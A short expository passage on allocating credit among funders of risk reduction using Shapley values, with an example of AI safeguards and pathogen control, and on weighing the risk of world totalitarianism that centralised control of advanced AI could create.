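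The Shapley value is useful when funders share credit. If one foundation pays for AI safeguards and another for control of pathogens, they could claim to have prevented 1.2 and 1.5 points of epidemic risk, which would count some of the reduction twice. Shapley shares of 0.6 and 0.9 would avoid the double counting in a joint report. But they would be a poor guide to the next grant, because if the second foundation had already eliminated the danger from pathogens, AI safeguards would prevent no further epidemics.

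Funders should also subtract any danger their remedy creates. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become an excuse for world government. He put the chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. A treaty on AI inspections falls far short of creating a world state, so it would add only a small part of that risk, but a plan to give one authority control of all advanced AI could add much more.
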